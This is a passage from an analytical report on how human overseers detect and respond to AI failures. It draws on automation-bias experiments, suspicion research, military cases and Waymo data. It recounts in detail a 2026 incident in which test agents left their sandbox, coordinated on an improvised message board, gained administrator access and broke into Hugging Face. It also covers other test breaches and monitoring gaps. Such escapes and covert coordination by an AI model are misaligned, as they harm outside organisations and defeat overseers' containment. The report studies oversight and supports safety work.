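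Participants had little opportunity to find out how reliable the robot was. Holbrook and colleagues never told them which answers had been right, although the robot said that it could make mistakes. The only other clue was that it disagreed with them half the time. For a participant who is right 72% of the time, six disagreements in 12 trials are only about twice as likely with a robot that guesses as with one that is right 90% of the time. A participant who was unsure of her own answers might also have concluded that the disagreements came from her own guessing.

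People who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to reverse their answers, which also suggests that they believed it. But they gave those ratings after the mission, so some may have rated it highly to justify having followed it. The stakes did have some effect. Participants were less willing to change their answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, so they seem to have been reluctant to risk killing civilians on the robot's advice.

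Students and online volunteers may also be easier to sway than people with military training. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with the general public on an identification task with AI advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. The cadets may have known more about the task or taken it more seriously, so the comparison does not show that training caused the difference. These rates cannot be compared directly with those from the drone mission because the tasks and counting methods differed.

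#### Drones that explained their mistakes

An AI system's explanations of its actions can mislead the people supervising it. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, showed recordings of simulated search-and-rescue missions to 78 online workers and seven people with drone experience. The display showed what each drone had detected and how it was responding. In one recording, a drone mistook an object for a person and began to follow it. Five of the seven experts accepted that the object was a person.

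Online workers who watched that recording answered about 23% of questions about the situation correctly, compared with 62.5% among those who watched a drone correctly report mist. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse. However, the drones reported their assessments in every recording, so the study had no comparison group without explanations. The recordings also differed in difficulty. Ten comments about the mistaken drone mentioned trouble recognising objects in its video, compared with one about the drone in the mist.

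Two other recordings make a fairer comparison because each contained one false report of mist and one true report of a person. Workers got 39.5% of the situation right with brief explanations and 32% with detailed ones. The extra detail may have made workers less accurate, but the groups were small and the gap could easily be due to chance.

The study gives better evidence about how attention and interpretation fail. About 81% of the workers who watched the mistaken drone said they had looked at its video or wanted to. Many were therefore looking in the right place, but the drone's report may have shaped how they interpreted an unclear picture. When two drones reported events at once, only about 20% of workers said they had viewed both videos, and the most common complaint in the study was that things happened too fast. Workers could not stop a drone in any of the recordings, so the study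 measured what they believed was happening rather than what they would have let the drone do.

#### A car that gives no warning

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) studied people who could stop a harmful action. Twenty-four drivers used a simulator to drive a partly automated car along a two-lane road. On each of eight automated trips, the car at some point steered towards a motorcycle without any alert. The researchers had warned the drivers that the system might cause collisions and that they would have to intervene when it behaved unsafely.

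On four of the trips, the driver and the car both applied force to the steering wheel continuously (shared control). On the other four, the car steered alone until the driver pushed hard enough to take over (traded control). Drivers reacted much more slowly under traded control, by about 1.3 standard deviations, and came closer in time to hitting the motorcycle.

The same people drove under both forms of control, with the same warning and the same kind of failure, so what they had heard about the car can't explain why they reacted faster under shared control. Trust is also an unlikely explanation, because drivers reported more trust in the car under shared control. Keeping their hands engaged in the steering probably helped them notice or correct the swerve sooner. But the trust result comes from a single question in an exploratory analysis, and the reaction-time measure may have favoured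 shared control, since a driver already pressing on the wheel could register a response without having decided to intervene.

Drivers who reacted more slowly also tended to feel more in control. George and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that drivers may feel more in control when they make a late, large correction than an early, small one. So asking these drivers whether they had control would have been a poor way to find out who was intervening in time.

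### Belief or attention

The drone mission gives the clearest evidence that overseers approve harmful actions because of what they believe about the AI. Participants paid attention and formed their own view, then deferred to a robot they thought was better than they were. *Bias in the Loop* also supports this explanation, because favourable attitudes to AI were linked to fewer corrections. Participants in both studies brought or formed their own beliefs, so neither study shows how many errors a change in belief would prevent.

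The driving study is the best evidence that attention matters, because engagement with the wheel changed while the warning stayed the same. The recordings with two simultaneous drone reports also suggest that attention matters, and the extra work of correcting AI suggestions suggests that effort does too. *Looks Fine to Me* doesn't fit either explanation neatly. Most participants believed the code was right, and most had made some effort to check it, but many didn't know what to look for or settled for a test that could not have found the fault. We can't attribute the results of Anthropic's planted-command study to either explanation without knowing who read the command.

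Overseers can also stop paying attention because they believe the system is safe. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one person described checking an AI system's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." A developer who answers email while her agent works may have decided weeks ago, because of its good record, that its commands weren't worth reading. She may then approve a dangerous command without having formed any opinion about it. Eye tracking would show that she wasn't paying attention, but not that she had stopped because she judged the agent safe.

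## What do overseers do when they suspect malice or face an AI they fear?

Most people who approved harmful actions in the studies above either thought well of the AI or had stopped watching it. Suspicion should make both less likely, because a suspicious person thinks harder about what she sees. *The construct of suspicion* (Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield, 2014) reviews research from psychology, marketing, neuroscience and other fields, and proposes that a person is suspicious when she is uncertain, thinks harder than usual (for example, about alternative explanations for something that doesn't fit), and perceives a possible intent to do harm, all at the same time.

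Suppose the coding agent tells the developer that her project is fully committed, but the list beside the prompt shows changed files. If she merely has low trust in the agent, she attributes the mismatch to carelessness, refuses the command and carries on. If she is suspicious, she wonders whether the agent made a mistake or whether someone who means her harm hid an instruction in a file it read, telling it to destroy her work.

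An overseer is suspicious only when all three parts are present. If she is certain that an attacker controls the agent, she has nothing left to wonder about and can disconnect it. An overseer who is puzzled by an odd command but doesn't imagine that anyone means harm is only confused. The theory concerns what the overseer perceives, so it applies whether or not an AI system can have intentions.

In Bobko and colleagues' analysis, trust inhibits suspicion and distrust can trigger it. Lyons (2015) instead lists trust, distrust and suspicion as orthogonal, which strictly means that each varies independently of the others. Both claims can't be literally true, since inhibition would tend to make trust and suspicion move in opposite directions. They are compatible if "orthogonal" means only that researchers should measure the three separately. A US Air Force research programme developed separate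 measures, which Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues (2017) describe in *Suspicion, Trust, and Automation*. The programme's State Suspicion Index measures how suspicious a person is at the moment, and its Suspicion Propensity Index uses short scenarios to measure how prone a person is to suspicion in general.

### Why malice changes the value of a clean record

Most research on trust in automation concerns machines that fail because they are not good enough. *Integrity-Based Trust Violations Within Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), from the Naval Postgraduate School, calls these failures competence-based violations of trust. It argues that researchers should also study integrity-based violations, because advances in AI and cyber warfare could change how people perceive machines. An agent would commit this kind of violation if an attacker had compromised it or if it schemed against its users.

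An overseer should treat suspected malice differently from a suspected fault because a long clean record is good evidence against a fault but may be worthless as evidence against malice. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that her agent has a fault that makes one command in 100 harmful, and that otherwise it is harmless. A faulty agent would get through 300 commands without harm only about 5% of the time. After 300 clean commands, she should lower her estimate of the chance that the agent is faulty from 1% to about 0.05%.

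Now suppose the 1% is her estimate that an attacker controls the agent and is waiting for it to handle something valuable. The attacker would also produce 300 clean commands, so her estimate should stay at 1%, and she is right to remain wary.

This reasoning can also make a suspicion impossible to disprove, since any clean record could be the work of a patient enough attacker. A suspicious overseer therefore needs evidence that would look different if the agent were hostile. Asking the agent to check its own statement may expose a careless mistake, but a compromised agent could repeat the false statement. It is better for her to run `git status` herself, because the result doesn't depend on what the agent tells her.

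### Officers and a vehicle under attack

In *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*, Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019) tested the theory on people supervising a machine. Thirty-two air force officers each carried out eight simulated missions with an unmanned ground vehicle, and in some missions a cyber-attack interfered with the vehicle. An automated detector called the sentinel was supposed to warn of attacks, but it sometimes missed one and sometimes raised a false alarm. Gay and colleagues note that the military normally trains operators to trust their systems rather than suspect them.

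The officers grew more suspicious when an attack and an alert came together, but not when an alert came alone. They also grew more suspicious when an attack came without an alert, and in those missions they looked for more information, took longer to respond and disagreed more about what to do. Gay and colleagues judged 17.2% of the responses less desirable and counted another 21.9% as over-reliance. When the sentinel raised a false alert, 95.3% of responses were highly desirable.

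These percentages fit 64 responses for each kind of mission, or two missions of each kind per officer. If so, 14 of the 64 responses to an unannounced attack showed over-reliance, 11 were less desirable, and the other 39 (61%) were satisfactory. Only three of the 64 responses to a false alert were unsatisfactory.

The false-alert missions count against the idea that people act mainly on a belief about danger. The sentinel had alerted the officers to an attack, but the vehicle was behaving normally, and they nearly always responded well. The unannounced attacks also count against it, because the officers had no warning and presumably became suspicious from something they saw in the mission itself.

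The 14 cases of over-reliance are better evidence that belief played a role. If those officers took the lack of an alert from the sentinel to mean that the vehicle was safe, their belief in the detector outweighed signs of trouble that made their colleagues suspicious. But they may instead have failed to notice the signs, as people using a reliable system often do. The result doesn't distinguish these explanations any better than Anthropic's planted-command test did.

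It's also unclear how much the officers should have trusted the alerts. If the remaining four missions were split evenly between correct alerts and correct silence, the sentinel raised an alert in half of the missions with an attack and half of those without. The alerts would then have given no information about whether there was an attack, and the officers would have been right to ignore them. They could hardly have worked this out in eight missions, but those who checked the vehicle themselves didn't have to know how reliable the alerts were.

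#### Did suspicion make the officers worse?

More suspicious officers made worse decisions and took longer to make them. Suspicion may have caused this, for instance by leading officers to chase unlikely explanations while the vehicle was in danger. But the officers were not assigned different levels of suspicion. Attacks made them suspicious and also made their decisions harder, so suspicion and poor performance would go together even if suspicion had no effect on performance. Comparing more and less suspicious officers within the same mission would remove this problem.

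The evidence on speed is also slightly confusing. Gay's dissertation, *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, reports a negative correlation between suspicion and response time. Read literally, this means suspicious officers responded faster, whereas in the 2019 article they responded more slowly after an unannounced attack. The dissertation may have scored time so that quicker responses earned higher numbers, in which case the two accounts agree.

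In the dissertation, Gay found that alerts don't create suspicion by themselves but can prompt a wider search for information, which may then lead to suspicion. A red label on `git reset --hard`, for example, would prompt the developer to run `git status`. If she found no uncommitted changes, she would approve the command, and her approvals wouldn't show that the label had changed how she supervised the agent.

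The officers did much better than Anthropic's testers, who approved about 86% of planted dangerous commands. However, the officers faced an attack in about half of their missions, and they knew from having a detector that attacks were possible. Real operators may go years without an attack. People are more likely to miss harm when it is rare, so the experiment probably overstates how often an operator in the field would notice an unannounced attack. It was also too short to show whether the officers would eventually stop checking after repeated false alerts.

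### When an AI runs the crisis

The officers had to decide whether something was wrong with their own vehicle. Christopher Whyte, who studies homeland security at Virginia Commonwealth University, has examined how professionals respond when they already know an AI is involved and the question is how much it controls.

In his first simulation, a foreign government interfered in an election. According to VCU's Wilder School, where Whyte works, one group of participants faced human hackers, a second faced hackers who used AI as a "tactical" aid, and the third learned that a "strategic" AI program was orchestrating the whole campaign.

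Participants in the first two groups generally responded as they had been trained to. Those facing the strategic AI tended to doubt their training, hesitated to act, and were more likely to ask for more intelligence. In earlier experiments with the imaginary assistant Corion, describing an AI as autonomous made people see slightly more harm in AI. Whyte's simulation goes further by recording what people decided to do, though in a game rather than a real crisis.

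The professionals' hesitation may have been sensible. They presumably trained against human opponents, and an AI might move faster or choose different targets. People with good reason to doubt that their usual methods apply should want more information before using them. To show that the professionals were too cautious, an experiment would need a correct answer to compare with theirs, such as the response that limited the damage most.

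A small group, who believed that AI could eventually replace their profession entirely, reacted in the opposite way. When they faced the strategic AI, they took risks and made decisions that contradicted their training. Whyte (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the "Great Machine" Problem*, calls this way of thinking a "Great Machine" problem, in which people treat a technology as one overwhelming force and overlook what it can and cannot do. Education did little to make these participants more prudent.

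This is evidence that belief matters, since people facing the same simulated threat acted differently depending on what they thought about AI. But participants already had their beliefs before the study, and those who expected AI to replace their profession may have differed in other ways, such as their appetite for risk. The group was also small. If one in ten of 700 participants held the belief, for example, only about 23 of them would have faced each scenario. And expecting AI to replace your profession isn't the same as fearing it. A person could welcome the change, so the rashness may not have been a response to fear.

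Accounts of the study differ on who took part and on the role of training. The Wilder School describes almost 700 professionals from the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and Slovenia, while the paper's abstract describes national security decision-makers "from across the United States." The abstract may cover only the American participants, in which case its findings rest on fewer people. According to the abstract, the effects depended on how much training participants had, but the school reports that experience and education made no difference to how people reacted to the strategic AI. It is therefore uncertain whether training would reduce the hesitation.

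The larger limitation is that the AI belonged to an adversary. The participants were defending an election from it and had no authority over it, so they couldn't refuse its requests or switch it off, whereas an overseer can usually do both. The simulation is therefore evidence about oversight only by analogy.

#### An AI with authority to decide

Whyte's later paper, *Bolts from the blue*, is closer to oversight because the unfamiliar AI is one of the tools available to the officials handling the crisis. According to the VCU Wilder School's summary, Whyte ran two large simulations with military and policy professionals and compared three conditions: no AI, AI that supported human decisions, and AI with the authority to decide.

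The pattern was similar. When AI was in charge of several aspects of the crisis, participants hesitated, reported more uncertainty and asked for more information. When it was only a tactical aid, they behaved much as officials do in a crisis without AI. This similarity makes it less likely that the first result was specific to a hostile AI. People seem to slow down when an AI has a large role, whichever side it is on.

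Fear is only one possible reason for this behaviour. Giving an AI authority to decide changes the situation, not just its description, because officials may no longer know who is in command or who will answer for a mistake. Whyte attributes the behaviour to compounding uncertainties about what the technology can do, who commands it and who is morally responsible. An official could hesitate over the last two while believing that the AI was safe. Whyte also concludes that exposure to a technology alone will not remove the effect, because familiarity doesn't settle questions of command and responsibility.

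Whyte (2023), in *Learning to trust Skynet*, found something like the reverse. In two experiments on cyber conflict, decision-makers were willing to act on less information when they thought a human was involved, even if the process also used AI. Technical expertise helped people judge how credible and useful an input was, but it helped less when they thought a human was involved. An overseer might therefore check an agent's proposal less carefully after hearing that a colleague had looked at it, whether or not the colleague read it properly.

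#### Players who did not change course

Other professionals have reacted less to AI. *Algorithmic Stability* describes wargames that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran in 2023. The 29 players, who each had at least ten years of national security experience, managed a crisis with a fictional nuclear rival. One group received an intelligence estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, and the other was told that those capabilities were unknown. All other information was the same for both groups.

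In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, and the groups' choices showed no statistically significant difference. CSIS concludes that the balance of AI capabilities did not alter how players approached the crisis. But with 14 or 15 people in each group, the games could reliably detect only a very large difference, of roughly one standard deviation. Players also discussed the crisis together, so their choices were not fully independent.

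The groups did differ in their discussions, where players who didn't know what the rival's AI could do wanted more diplomatic contact to reduce the uncertainty. Both groups favoured gathering more intelligence, which suggests that seeking information is partly how experienced people respond to any crisis. Neither group heard that an AI was running the rival's campaign, so the result doesn't contradict Whyte's. It suggests that the presence of AI in the background isn't enough to change what professionals do.

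### Delay, search and shutdown

In these studies, frightened overseers more often waited and looked for information than stopped the system. None of the studies gave people a simple choice between checking an AI and shutting it down, so they can't show how often fear leads to each. The decision rule described earlier suggests when to expect each response.

In the earlier example, the developer loses five minutes if she refuses needlessly and four hours if she approves something harmful. A check that settles whether the action is harmful is worth at most the time she would expect to lose without it, assuming she chose the better of approving and refusing.

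| Estimated chance of harm | Best choice without a check | Longest check worth making |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Approve | 14 seconds |
| 2% | About equal | 4.8 minutes |
| 50% | Refuse | 2.5 minutes |
| 95% | Refuse | 15 seconds |

Checking is most valuable when an overseer is near her threshold for refusing, where she is least sure what to do. A little fear should make a relaxed overseer check more, but more fear should make an already worried one check less, because she is increasingly sure that she should refuse. The same warning could therefore have opposite effects on two overseers, and might seem to do nothing in an experiment that averaged them.

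The hesitant professionals in Whyte's simulations behaved like people near the threshold. The rash minority are harder to explain this way, since they neither gathered more information nor held back. They may have thought that waiting would put them at a disadvantage against an AI that could outpace them, but the simulations don't establish that.

Hesitation can prevent harm when an agent is waiting for approval, because the command doesn't run until the developer decides, and she loses only time. But an agent that is already working continues while she hesitates. If it is wrongly deleting ten database records a second, it will delete 300 while she spends half a minute reading its log. The officers with the ground vehicle and the professionals defending an election were in this second situation, because an attack doesn't stop while its target looks for information.

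The same level of fear could therefore lead to false alarms in one arrangement and misses in the other. A developer who approves each command might slow down and refuse too many. Someone supervising ten running agents might read one agent's log closely and leave the other nine unwatched.

Researchers who count only refusals and shutdowns would miss much of how overseers respond to an AI they fear or suspect of malice. They would also need to record how long overseers take to decide, what they look at first, and whether the system keeps running while they look.

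## What do real incidents show about warning signs and responses?

Incident reports can supply some of what those experiments left out, including how long overseers took to decide and whether the system kept running in the meantime. One of the fullest is OpenAI's report on an internal test in July 2026, during which its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble about six weeks earlier.

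The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on a sandbox to contain them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) is mostly about the agents, but it also describes what staff noticed and decided.

### What OpenAI's staff saw and did

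| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
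| 5 July | An outage led responders to an administrator-level compromise of an internal software service | They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known weakness; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Nothing: the agents broke into Hugging Face unnoticed by OpenAI | The tests continued |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity led responders back to ExploitGym | OpenAI began stopping the runs |

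The late-May sighting was arguably the most important, because it showed that the sandbox wasn't containing the agents. OpenAI doesn't describe how dangerous the team thought the sighting was, or whom they told. They may have thought it was harmless. The first note on the message board, two weeks earlier, was a request for a file missing from a task, which looks more like an overeager attempt to finish the work than an attack. It is hard to tell whether the team saw little threat or communicated poorly, since people seldom report things they consider trivial.

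The responders on 27 June had traced the alert to its source and knew about the message board, so poor communication can't fully explain their decision. Perhaps they weren't alarmed because ExploitGym involves attacking software. Suspicious network activity is strong evidence of trouble in an ordinary program, but it is weaker evidence in a hacking test, where a well-contained agent might also produce some. The message board should have worried them more, because the test didn't require one.

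The responders also did not know that agents had gained administrator-level control of the software service the day before. Nobody discovered this until 5 July, so the measured threat on 27 June was lower than the actual danger.

By 5 July the evidence was severe, and responders acted on it, but they seem to have treated the problem as a weakness in the software rather than a tendency of the agents. They blocked the weakness, OpenAI reported it to the service's developer, and the tests resumed two days after the discovery.

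Fixing that one weakness was not enough. Within about a day of the restart, agents had reached the internet by another route. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI later found training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around restrictions, which the fix had not addressed.

Poor communication probably contributed to the restart. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the broader implications of the message board and the internet access were "not yet understood" on 5 July. The leaders responsible for the response didn't know about the message board, although on-call staff had found it eight days earlier and another team had seen it in May. Knowing about it would have given the leaders more reason to ask what the agents might do next.

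Pressure to release on time may have mattered too. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report about two employees who emailed executives months before the breach, worried that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

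If this account is right, some managers thought delay was very expensive, and a person on call might have known that without asking. But the emails were about monitoring in general, and the employees spoke anonymously. The report doesn't establish why staff let the run continue on 27 June or why the tests resumed on 7 July.

In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that OpenAI's report doesn't include employees' reasoning. Without it, we can't tell whether the on-call staff thought the run was safe or thought that stopping it would cost too much. The evidence that communication was poor in July is stronger, because OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders lacked information that other staff had.

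### Judging the decisions without knowing the ending

Knowing about the breach makes it easy to exaggerate what the warnings showed. OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further, but an earlier response might not have prevented the breach. Stopping the run on 27 June would have ended only that run. Even after responders took the whole service offline on 5 July, agents in later runs got out.

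Reviews of an incident can also turn up warning signs that no overseer saw. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and sent unusual files to the company's servers as early as 13 May. He argues that detecting this at the time could have prevented the July breach. He may be right, but this is a criticism of OpenAI's monitoring rather than of how overseers responded, because nobody had noticed the activity.

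The threshold described earlier is a fairer way to judge the June decision. If one in 100 alerts like this one comes before a serious breach, staff should stop the run when a breach would be more than 99 times as bad as an interrupted test. A break-in at another company could easily be that much worse than losing a few hours of testing.

The advice on 27 June looks like a mistake by this standard, even without hindsight. But that conclusion depends heavily on the 1% figure, and OpenAI's report doesn't include the number of similar alerts that weren't followed by a breach. If only one in 100,000 came before a breach, stopping every time could waste a great deal of work. Staff could also have taken a less disruptive step than stopping, such as asking other teams whether they had seen anything similar. They might then have learned about the May sighting, and that agents had already reached the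 internet.

### The same company, a few weeks later

When the alert on 19 July led back to ExploitGym, OpenAI began stopping the runs the same day. It didn't connect its agents to the Hugging Face breach until 20 July, so it acted before it knew of any harm outside the company.

Staff nevertheless had more reason for alarm than in June. They had discovered the compromise on 5 July, and Hugging Face had announced a security incident on 16 July, although OpenAI contacted the company the next day only as a customer concerned about its own data. The new alert may also have looked more serious than the old one. We therefore can't say whether staff stopped the runs because they had become more fearful or because the evidence was worse.

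In another escape at OpenAI in September, a model in training used a misconfigured network setting to reach the internet, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, for its most advanced models while it strengthened containment.

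Staff had also seen forbidden internet access in May, and there is no record of a pause then. The later response to similar evidence was far stronger, as we would expect if the breach had raised perceived threat. But by then OpenAI had also installed new monitors and written rules for when staff should pause a run, the public was paying attention, and Alabama's attorney general had sent the company a subpoena. Any of these could have strengthened the response even if staff's beliefs about the agents hadn't changed.

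### When the test environment is not what staff think it is

Tests at companies other than OpenAI also reached real systems. Sabin reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real-world systems during testing before release. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic disclosed its models' breaches on 30 July. The breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April.

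An overseer who is right about the model can still miss a real attack if the test is misconfigured. Suppose she knows that an agent will attack any target it is given, but believes that every target is a simulation. An attack on a real company will then look exactly like the behaviour she is there to measure. Similarly, the developer could carefully read and fully understand her agent's command to delete a database, and still approve it because she wrongly believed the database was a copy.

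It is unclear from Sabin's account when Anthropic's staff noticed the breaches. If they saw signs in April and carried on, their decision would resemble OpenAI's in June, but if they found the breaches only by going back through old logs, they had no warning to respond to. The three to four months between the earliest of these evaluations and the disclosure fit either possibility.

### Caution before any harm

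Companies have sometimes acted on a possible danger before seeing any harm from it. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on its own virtual computer. In the *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025), the company said it was treating the product as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological or chemical harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but added the corresponding safeguards as a precaution.

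This looks like reasoned caution, because the possible harm was extreme and the company could protect against it without withholding the product. If the classification was a false alarm, the result was some extra monitoring and some refusals of harmless biology questions. Even a small probability of serious harm would justify accepting that.

OpenAI's restrictions in August 2026 were more disruptive. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) attributes the restrictions to the breach and to preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity,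 which is above "High" in OpenAI's framework.

The August restrictions are therefore a poor example of acting on belief alone. The breach had shown what OpenAI's agents could do when containment failed, and this was relevant evidence about a more capable successor. OpenAI cited the breach and Astra's test results together, so we can't tell whether it would have paused training over the test results alone.

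In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that it ended the pause by restarting the large run on 28 August, and that it classified Astra as Critical on 1 September. The classification fits the company's earlier concern but doesn't independently confirm it, because OpenAI made both judgements. Holding a run until better safeguards are in place is easier to justify than halting it indefinitely, because the harm from a false alarm is limited.

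OpenAI did not always put speed first before August. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz quotes an employee who writes as roon, who said that the company had taken down a "well loved system" for further testing even though this hurt its own internal work. Evidently some people at OpenAI could stop a system they valued, so a general refusal to accept delays is a less plausible explanation for the June decision.

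### Three military decisions

Military crews have long had to decide whether to believe an automated system, often with little time. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system misclassified coalition aircraft in two incidents, and three people died. Kahn and colleagues describe how crews were encouraged to trust Patriot by its earlier success, by Army guidance that made automatic engagement the default, and by training that relied on rote drills. Yet in some of the incidents Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the engagement.

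These Patriot crews had reason to fear incoming missiles, which is different from fearing the system that was supposed to stop them. Fear of an enemy can make an operator readier to approve what a defensive system recommends. Refusing was also more dangerous for the crews than for the developer, who loses five minutes by refusing a harmless command. If a crew had refused to engage a real missile, the missile could have killed the people the battery was protecting.

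The crew of the US warship *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake in 1988. Their combat system, AEGIS, correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew reported a descending military aircraft, and the ship shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. Their expectation of an attack outweighed the system's accurate information. They were already fighting Iranian vessels and had received warnings of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had struck another US ship, the *Stark*, the year before.

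On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly reported the alarm as false. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that the system was new, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm.

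Petrov and the *Vincennes* crew both trusted their instincts over their instruments, but Petrov had better grounds, so his case doesn't show that overseers should generally do the same. The warning of five missiles didn't fit his idea of a real attack. Such a report was improbable if an attack had begun, which made it weak evidence of one. He also had radar as a second source of information, whereas the *Vincennes* crew misread the information they had. Petrov said afterwards that he hadn't been certain, so a careful person with the same evidence might have decided differently.

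### Take-overs that prevented nothing

Most incident reports describe misses. False alarms are harder to find because someone has to work out what would have happened if the overseer had done nothing. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) did this for Waymo's self-driving cars in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*. During 2019, the cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, with trained operators who could take over at any time.

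Whenever an operator took over, Waymo simulated the next few seconds as if the car had kept driving itself with the software it was running that day. If the car's simulated path crossed the recorded path of another road user, a second model estimated how that person would have braked or swerved. Some kind of contact occurred in 29 of the simulated cases, less than 0.1% of the total.

Operators took over for many reasons, and Schwall and colleagues note that only a tiny fraction of take-overs had anything to do with safety, so it would be wrong to count the other 99.9% as false alarms. If 29 cases were less than 0.1% of the total, there were more than 29,000 take-overs, or at least one for every 210 miles. Suppose the total was about 29,000 and all 29 predicted contacts came from take-overs made for safety. If one take-over in 100 was for safety, about 10% of the safety take-overs prevented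 a contact. If only one in 1,000 was, all of them did. The false-alarm rate could therefore be anywhere from very high to zero, depending on the share of take-overs made for safety, which Waymo didn't publish.

The simulations provide more evidence of the benefits of operator intervention. Eight of the 47 real and simulated contacts were serious enough that an airbag would probably have gone off, and five of those eight happened only in simulation because operators had apparently prevented them. In most of the real contacts, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo car, which an operator could have done little to avoid.

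A needless refusal by the developer may still have been the right decision, and so may a take-over that prevented nothing, since the take-over interrupted automated driving for only a few seconds. The results also depend on Waymo's own models of how people respond in an emergency. Each model produced a single response, although real drivers vary. Schwall and colleagues call the simulations informative but not definitive.

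OpenAI has since replayed records of the agents' activity during the July breach with its new monitors running. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company had not been running its monitors for misaligned behaviour during the original tests.

Unlike Waymo's simulations, which removed a real intervention, OpenAI's replay added an alert that had not occurred. The replay can't show whether anyone would have acted on that alert, and on 27 June staff had an alert and let the run continue. It also doesn't measure the false-alarm rate, so a monitor that flagged every run would have done just as well. Diario TI reports that nobody has published an independent check of the result.

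For coding agents, a closer equivalent of Waymo's method would be to run refused commands in a disposable copy of the project. If the developer refused `git reset --hard`, running it in the copy would show whether she would have lost uncommitted work. Repeating this for thousands of refusals would give a direct estimate of how many were unnecessary, but only for harm that a copy could reproduce, such as deleted files. It might miss harm such as an embarrassing email to a customer.

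### What the public record leaves out

Organisations rarely publish cases where oversight worked, so the public record makes overseers look worse than they are. Suppose one company has 50 dangerous test runs and its staff stop 45, while another has five and its staff stop none. If every run that continues leads to a publicly reported breach, outsiders will see five breaches at each company and won't be able to tell that the first company's staff stopped 90% of its dangerous runs.

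The successes that become public aren't a fair sample either. Petrov's decision stayed secret until the 1990s, and people remember it because so much was at stake. OpenAI described its quick response in September while explaining its new monitoring system, so it had a reason to choose an example that went well. An officer who correctly dismissed a minor false warning, or an engineer who stopped a test that would have been harmless, is unlikely to appear in any report.

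Many failures are also missing from the record. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had reported them. The Next Web notes that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but only once a model is on the market. OpenAI never released the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face breach.

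Even complete incident records would be little use for studying perceived threat unless staff wrote down their estimates at the time. One engineer may remember feeling uneasy on 27 June, while a colleague remembers that nobody could have guessed, but both now know the outcome, which may have shaped their memories. A log entry from the time with the estimated chance of serious harm and the reason for not stopping would be far better evidence than either memory.

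## What helps overseers respond to evidence?

Overseers in the earlier studies failed to stop harm because they trusted a system too much, because they weren't paying attention, or because refusing took effort. Fixing one of these problems may do nothing for the others. A more accurate reliability score won't help a developer who doesn't read it because she is answering email. An alert could bring her back to the screen, but it won't help much if refusing the command would add an hour to her work.

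### Confidence scores

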